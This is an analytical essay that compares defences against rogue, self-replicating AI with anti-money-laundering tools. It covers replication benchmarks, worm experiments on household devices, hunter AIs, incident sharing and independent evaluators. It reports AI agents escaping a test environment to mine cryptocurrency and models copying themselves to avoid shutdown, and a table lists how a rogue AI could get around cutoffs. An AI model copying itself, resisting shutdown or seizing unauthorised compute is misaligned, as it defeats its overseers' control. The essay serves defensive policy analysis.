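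Most 2025 results on whether AI models can copy themselves were reassuring. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the leading models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. *SOCK*, a benchmark for self-copying (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025), also found significant obstacles to making copies that last.

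In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a computer and set up a working copy of an AI model there. The Claude models improved quickly at this task. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of the attempts it didn't refuse. Opus 4.5 managed 16 per cent six months later, and Opus 4.6 reached 81 per cent in February 2026. The Claude models copied Qwen, an open-weight model, because they had no access to their own files. A small version of Qwen copied itself in 33 per cent of attempts.

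In another test, the small model spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction. But the researchers had told the agent to spread, and had set up every target with a known type of weakness and no additional defences. Air and colleagues point out that the experiments measure whether a model can copy itself, not whether it would try to.

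There is less evidence on whether models would try. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 models, and 11 copied themselves after instructions such as "prevent yourself from being killed". That instruction doesn't tell the model to copy itself, but a person still gave it a reason to. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a case with less prompting. Scientists linked with the Chinese company Alibaba said that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. The agent took computing power it wasn't supposed to use, which is one step towards surviving on its own.

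### Television boxes as a hiding place

The largest models have to run in data centres, where an operator can shut them down, but a small model could run on cheap household devices that nobody watches. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be months away from spreading across such devices.

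*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. The model ran, though slowly. The researchers also released an AI worm on a simulated network of eight machines. With GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but couldn't combine them. At the rate small models have been improving, the researchers expect one to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

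Gregory Kurtzer, who runs a software company, objected that the test "was engineered to succeed, and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline". The researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents were instructed to spread, and the target machines required no password. His criticism is fair for small models, since none completed the task, but it is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the danger, because many household devices have poor security and a criminal could supply the instructions.

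Running on household devices would also be awkward for the AI. If each of the 15 boxes is switched on and connected 95 per cent of the time, all 15 will be available only 46 per cent of the time, so the AI would need spares. At the same ratio of boxes to parameters, a model with 5 trillion parameters, which Nolan gives as a rough size for some of the largest, would need nearly 2,900 boxes, so an AI that fled to household devices would have to be small.

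### How fast would a hunter have to work?

Zhou and Freeman expect an AI that spread this way to take days to double its numbers. If it took three days, a thousand copies would become about a million in a month, and a defensive AI would have to delete about a fifth of all copies every day to keep the number steady. If the defensive AI deleted 99 per cent of a million copies and then stopped, the remaining 10,000 could grow back to a million in about 20 days.

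When a defensive AI deletes one copy of a rogue AI, the other copies can replace it. This is an important difference from money laundering, where a drug dealer has $1 million less after a court seizes $1 million from him.

Hunters also have the base-rate problem. Suppose a hunter checks a billion computers, 10,000 of them infected, with 95 per cent recall and a false positive rate of one in 100,000. It would correctly identify 9,500 infected computers and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. If a person spent 20 minutes checking each case before the hunter deleted anything, the checks would take about 6,500 hours. If nobody checked, more than half the deletions would be on uninfected computers, possibly including some in hospitals.

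The actual false positive rate may be even higher, because the rogue AI could be running a popular open-weight model. Thousands of businesses would have the same files on their servers, so finding them would not identify the rogue AI. The defensive AI would have to judge what the model was doing, which is already difficult for monitors that can read all of an agent's commands.

Repairing computers can stop the spread without anyone finding the copies. Suppose each copy attacks 20 vulnerable machines before somebody removes it, and 6 per cent of the attacks succeed. Each copy then produces an average of 1.2 new ones, so the number of copies grows. If owners repair half of those machines, the average falls to 0.6 and the outbreak dies out. Welchia may have helped most by installing the repair, which computer owners and software companies can do without a worm.

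### Who is behind the attack?

Before anyone releases a defensive AI to pursue an attacker, they have to know that the attacker is a rogue AI. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on a RAND crisis exercise that they ran four times that year with 50 players in total, about a third of them current or former government officials. The players advised a fictional US president. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible.

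The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks. It would be very hard to prepare for war with China while asking for its cooperation.

The exercise deliberately withheld the attacker's identity, so the players unsurprisingly spent much of their time trying to work it out. The more useful finding is that misidentifying the attacker could be seriously harmful. A defensive AI that pursued rogue systems would add to the confusion, because an American program that broke into Chinese computers to delete a rogue AI would look very much like an American cyberattack.

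The players did find some measures that made sense no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Banks can also act on suspicious activity without knowing who is behind it. Dennis Pruitt's bank could report him and close his account without finding out which drug dealer had supplied the cash.

In the second half of the exercise, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack. All four groups wanted to strike back, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then because the agents had spread so far. Smith and colleagues had written that spread into the story, so the exercise is better evidence for the value of acting early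 than for the likelihood of such a crisis.

### Defending particular systems

Nouri is more hopeful about defensive AI, largely because his "digital immune system" would stay inside the systems it protects. At a power company, for example, a model would learn the normal readings and flag unexpected code at a substation before it damaged equipment. In a laboratory that makes DNA, another model would compare each order with fragments of known pathogens and stop production if it found a match.

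This avoids several of the hunter's problems. The owner has agreed to the monitoring, the model has detailed information about one system, and it can block a harmful command without identifying who sent it. Nouri also points to a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems found and repaired software flaws automatically. Automatic repair was the useful part of what Welchia did, and these systems did it without breaking into other people's computers.

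False alarms would still matter. If such a model checked 10,000 events a day at each of 1,000 substations and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would raise 10 false alarms a day across the network. That would be manageable if each alarm disconnected one suspicious computer, but not if it cut the power to a town. Nouri also warns that attackers may tamper with the defensive models, which would be embedded deep in critical infrastructure.

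An immune system of this kind doesn't remove the rogue AI, which could keep running elsewhere and look for a system with weaker protection. Small utilities and local governments are the most likely to have weak protection, and Nouri wants public money and ready-made tools for them. But a rogue AI that can't get into power stations or DNA laboratories is much less dangerous.

### What a running AI can't do without

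Like a launderer, a running AI depends on other people's services. RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even an AI far more intelligent than people would have to work within the limits of computation and physics. In one way the AI is more exposed than a launderer, because it needs a working computer for as long as it runs, whereas a launderer can leave cash in a cupboard for a year.

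| What the rogue AI uses | Who could cut it off | How it could manage without them |
|---|---|---|
| A company's closed model | The company that runs the model | Switch to an open-weight model |
| Rented servers | The cloud provider | Break into someone else's computers |
| Bank or card payments | The bank or card company | Pay in cryptocurrency or steal computing power |
| A website that offers open-weight models | The website | Copy the files from a machine it already controls |
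| Stolen space in a data centre | The data centre's operator | Move a smaller model to household devices |
| Household devices | Each owner or internet provider | Spread to more devices |

The strongest controls are at the top of the table. If the rogue agent depends on a closed model, the developer can stop every copy at once by refusing their requests. A cloud provider can close an account or switch off a server, and would find the account sooner if it checked its customers. These companies don't have to break into anything, and they can reverse a mistake by restoring the service.

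Payment controls are weaker against rogue AI than against money laundering. Laundering requires moving money, but an AI on stolen computers may never need to buy anything. The agent that mined cryptocurrency also suggests that an AI could earn money without a bank account. It would need an exchange only to convert the cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and some server rental companies accept cryptocurrency directly.

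The bottom of the table has no equivalent of a bank. An internet provider can disconnect an infected television box, but it sees only its own customers, and a slow AI spread over thousands of homes might produce little traffic from each. The owner may notice only that the television is sluggish.

Even so, displacing a rogue AI can be worthwhile, as it can with launderers, if it leaves the AI with a weaker model and less computing power. The benefit will shrink as small models improve, because an AI that moves to household devices will lose less capability. Controls on large data centres should remain useful for longer against the most capable models, if those models still need hardware on that scale.

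How quickly people can respond depends on what they have arranged beforehand. Vermeer considered only what the United States could do alone, because a crisis would leave no time to negotiate with other countries, but he notes that advance planning would make other options possible. The players in RAND's exercise wanted a private channel to China for the same reason, along with communications that a rogue AI couldn't compromise.

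Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that much of that preparation was missing when they reviewed it for RAND in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. They recommended that governments share more information, including about who is using computing power, and that developers practise their emergency procedures. Without rules like those Pruitt's bank had to follow, an engineer working at night for a cloud company who notices an agent copying itself may have to decide alone whether to cut off a paying customer, and whom to call.

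## Which parts of financial crime control work better?

Tools that start with a victim or a named suspect seem to work better than screening every customer. The clearest results come from an American programme that returned about a quarter of the stolen money that victims reported to it in fiscal 2025. Such tools can't replace screening, because they depend on somebody noticing the crime first. AI companies have early versions of some of these tools, mostly voluntary and with few published results.

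### Freezing stolen money

Suppose a bookkeeper sends $900,000 to a new account abroad after getting an email that seems to come from a supplier. She discovers the fraud the next morning and tells the police and her bank. If the case reaches FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, FinCEN contacts the financial intelligence unit in the country that received the money, hoping someone there can freeze it before the thief moves it again.

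Victims reported $362.6 million to the programme in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN. Its partners froze $182.2 million, half of it from fake business emails like the one in the example, and $95.5 million went back to victims.

That is 26 per cent of the money reported, while Europol estimates that police in the EU seize less than 2 per cent of criminal earnings. But the programme handled only 392 referrals, averaging about $925,000 each. These were large thefts that somebody noticed early enough to try to recover the money, whereas Europol's estimate also covers crimes that nobody reported.

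Another advantage of the programme over screening is that the bookkeeper knows which transfer was criminal, so nobody has to search for it among millions of legitimate ones.

An AI counterpart would put the victim of a rogue or misused agent in touch with someone who could identify the model and switch it off. In 2026 this depends mostly on the developer. The Frontier Model Forum is a safety organisation that the large AI companies support. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident response as led by the developer's staff, with outside specialists and government agencies joining in serious cases. A company under attack may not know which developer to call, and if the agent runs on an open-weight model, no developer can stop it.

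The Forum warns that a duty to report incidents doesn't give anyone the capacity to respond. FinCEN's programme works because a partner abroad can freeze an account. A report about an AI agent would similarly need to reach someone who could get a cloud company to act the same night. Even then, switching off the agent wouldn't recover the files it had stolen.

The Forum also wants narrow definitions of a reportable incident, since broad ones could produce so many reports that serious cases would be hard to find. The American experience with suspicious activity reports (SARs) supports this. But the Forum's members would have to write the reports, which gives them another reason to prefer narrow definitions. The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, which outsiders would find hard to check.

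### Asking every bank about one suspect

Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, lets FinCEN ask banks across the country about named suspects. In fiscal 2025, 114 agencies made 1,065 requests, all but 58 of them about money laundering. Banks gave an average of about nine positive responses for each of the 6,883 suspects.

These responses can't be compared with the yield of bank alerts. If all 13,887 institutions on the contact list for requests had searched for every name, they would have made about 96 million searches, and only one in 1,500 would have found anything. That is less than half the rate at which alerts at large American banks led to follow-up by law enforcement. But a computer can search for a name in a moment, while an analyst may spend 20 minutes on an alert. A positive response also means only that the bank has found an account or transaction,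 which may involve only the suspect's wages.

| Tool | What starts it | Result in fiscal 2025 | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Response Program | A victim's report | $95.5 million returned | Thefts that nobody reported in time |
| Section 314(a) | An investigator's suspicion | 64,259 positive responses | Whether the accounts held criminal money |
| Section 314(b) | A bank's suspicion | More than 65,480 SARs cited it | Whether sharing improved the reports |

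Some evidence suggests that the requests help. Agencies had used section 314(a) in 14 of 37 successful prosecutions that they nominated for FinCEN's annual awards. They presumably nominate cases in which financial records were unusually useful, so the share among ordinary prosecutions is probably lower.

Starting from a named suspect also reduces the base-rate problem, because a detective with good evidence against someone is no longer searching among mostly honest customers.

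AI companies have no established channel like this. The police can send each company a separate legal demand, but they have to guess which companies the suspect used. With a shared channel, they could ask every AI developer and cloud company about the same name or payment card. For a rogue agent, which has no name, they could list server addresses or stolen passwords the agent had used.

Such a channel would need a stricter privacy rule than the one for banks, because a person's conversations with a chatbot reveal more than the existence of an account. Companies could answer only yes or no, and investigators would then need a warrant to read any conversations. Investigators would also have to ask quickly, since Anthropic keeps data from its most capable models for only 30 days.

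### When banks compare suspicions

Suppose Dennis Pruitt, the invented tile-shop owner, deposits $9,500 at each of three banks. Each bank sees only one deposit and may not find it suspicious. Section 314(b) of the same law lets registered institutions tell one another about suspected laundering and protects them from civil liability for doing so. If one of the banks becomes suspicious, it can ask the other two and learn that he has deposited $28,500 in total.

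FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* gives comparable figures for the previous year.

| Section 314(b) | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered institutions | More than 6,100 | More than 7,200 |
| Institutions that cited it in a SAR | 1,693 | More than 1,690 |
| SARs that cited it | 48,223 | More than 65,480 |

The number of these SARs grew by more than a third, but the number of institutions filing them stayed about the same. Fewer than a quarter of registered institutions cited the section, and the SARs that cited it made up only about 1.4 per cent of the total. Most banks either share little information or share it without mentioning that in their SARs.

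The figures also exclude customers whom information sharing between banks cleared. Ruth Keane, the café owner who sold her father's boat for cash, might have kept her account if her bank had asked the buyer's bank whether he had withdrawn the money. But if she had an account at a second bank, a question from the first might have led the second to close that account too, and neither would have told her why.

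### A British partnership

The Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce brings banks and the police together to work on specific cases. It began as a British pilot in 2015 with 12 organisations, and the partnership that grew out of it has more than 200, including telecommunications and technology companies. In ten years it supported over 1,200 operations and identified more than 10,000 criminal accounts, according to the National Crime Agency's *10 Year Anniversary of the UK's Public Private Partnerships*. The agency says its intelligence led directly to 419 arrests and the seizure or freezing of £250 million.

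In a 2023 case, the partners helped identify 11 new subjects and a bank account belonging to a criminal network that sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. One suspect was arrested in Spain and later sent to the United States for trial.

The totals are modest for a whole country, at about £25 million and 42 arrests a year. By comparison, The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* reports that the authorities froze £383 million in the year to March 2025. Much of that came from tens of thousands of requests that banks made to the authorities before going ahead with suspicious transactions. The agency also helps run the partnership and doesn't say how similar investigations fared without it, so the figures can't show how much the partnership added.

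Data Fusion, a newer part of the scheme, looks more like broad screening. Since July 2024, bank staff and the police have jointly analysed pooled account and transaction data. The pilot produced more than 300 pieces of intelligence for the police, and the agency has made it permanent. If the pool grows to include many customers nobody suspects, false alarms will become a problem again.

### What AI companies tell one another

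The Frontier Model Forum runs the nearest AI counterpart to section 314(b). In March 2025 its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats against them, and dangerous capabilities. A company may use what it receives only for safety and security, for example to improve its monitors.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The Forum says sharing has led to concrete improvements. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks members exchanged or how many attacks they stopped as a result, so outsiders know less about this scheme than about section 314(b).

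Banks share suspicions about customers, whereas the Forum's published examples are mostly about attack methods. Sharing methods is better for privacy, and it helps against everyone who uses the same jailbreak. But if OpenAI bans someone, sharing methods doesn't stop that person from opening an account with Anthropic the same day.

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, said they would use the Forum to share signs that Chinese companies were copying their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). One method of copying is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. The company can then release the copy as an open-weight model.

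Catching distillation requires the same kind of comparison that would expose Pruitt's three deposits, because a copier can spread its questions over many accounts at several companies. The companies could compare network addresses, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can find out that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. But changing one word changes an ordinary hash, so a careful copier could avoid a match.

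Progress has been slow. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress that members had been cautious even about discussing ways to spot distillation, and hadn't yet talked about stopping it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes the testimony, attributes this largely to fear of antitrust law.

### The antitrust objection

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a meeting where rival companies decide whom to refuse or when to release a product can look like a cartel. Just Security describes researchers who might need a slow legal review before warning a counterpart at another company about a flaw. Getting an advance opinion from the government often takes months.

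A July 2026 bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would exempt two kinds of cooperation between companies. They could exchange information about serious risks, including AI that evades human control, and they could agree to delay or limit a model if they notified the Justice Department first. In court, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons.

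Congress passed a similar exemption for cybersecurity in 2015. The year before, the antitrust agencies had said that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats, but their statement couldn't stop private lawsuits. Just Security's article makes a good case that AI companies need the same certainty, though its authors helped develop the bill.

Most of the opposition concerns agreements to slow AI development. A September 2026 lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally making one, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who heads one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubts the companies' sincerity. By October the Trump administration was calling their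 request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

Most of the antitrust experts on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though they thought guidance from the agencies would help. One panellist pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. But the Chamber had asked about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak reduces competition much less, and Congress could protect that kind of sharing without allowing joint delays.

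The bill would protect companies from antitrust claims but, unlike section 314(b), not from lawsuits by users whose conversations they shared with another company. A company that received the information would need controls on its use, but the bill doesn't require anyone to remove users' names before sharing it.

Even a generous exemption wouldn't bring everyone into the scheme. SpaceXAI and the smaller American developers are outside the Forum, although the Forum plans to try sharing with other companies. Its six current members include the makers of the strongest public models, so the scheme covers more than you'd expect from six companies. It still can't reach someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

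### Checking who rents the computers

Banks check customers before opening an account, and cloud companies could do the same before renting out large amounts of computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require this. The checks would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time. Cloud companies would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would build up the staff to run the scheme and seek similar rules abroad.

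The threshold would limit checks to a small share of customers. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, but only 200 rent enough chips to train a leading model. Spending 20 hours a year checking each of those 200 would take 4,000 hours, the work of about two full-time employees. Checking all million customers for 20 minutes each would take more than 330,000 hours.

Customers could still split their purchases as Pruitt splits his deposits, by renting a third of the chips from each of three companies. The threshold would also need regular updates. Because of inflation, the fixed $10,000 threshold for cash reports covers more and more ordinary deposits. A fixed computing threshold would instead miss dangerous models as training became more efficient. Even with updates, the threshold would do little against a rogue AI, because running copies of a model takes far less computing power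 than training one.

The US Commerce Department took up part of the idea in January 2024 by proposing that cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those training powerful models. A year later President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts more emphasis on tracking chips, and lists checking customers' information among the problems that technology alone cannot solve.

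### Who tests the monitors?

American banks must have someone independent test their anti-money-laundering programme. The tester can be an outside auditor or the bank's own audit staff, as long as they don't run the programme. Government examiners then review the bank and can demand changes.

AI companies have started to give outsiders access voluntarily. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes owning no shares in the company. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. However, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that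 Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

| | Bank's independent tester | Government bank examiner | METR at Anthropic |
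|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Legal requirement | Legal requirement | Anthropic's own commitment |
| Can order changes | No | Yes | No |
| Publishes findings | Usually not | Rarely, apart from penalties | Yes, with some redactions |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that the two have close ties. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

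Gyges is right that bank examiners have authority that AI evaluators lack. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and after TD Bank's guilty plea the authorities could impose an independent monitor for four years. But evaluators don't need legal power to find flaws. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. If Anthropic fixed them, the test was useful even though METR couldn't order the repairs.

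Evaluators who visit several companies can also compare them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR reports that, except where it says otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't check that, but a company that hid an important finding would risk METR disclosing it.

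An evaluator should first check how much activity the monitor covers. TD Bank left 92 per cent of its transaction volume unmonitored, and testing its software's accuracy wouldn't have revealed that. Someone with an employee's access could find out whether the monitor receives every agent's commands, including commands from agents started by other agents. The evaluator could then stage harmful actions and count how many the monitor misses. Even if it caught 50 out of 50, its true miss rate on actions of that kind could still be about 6 per cent.
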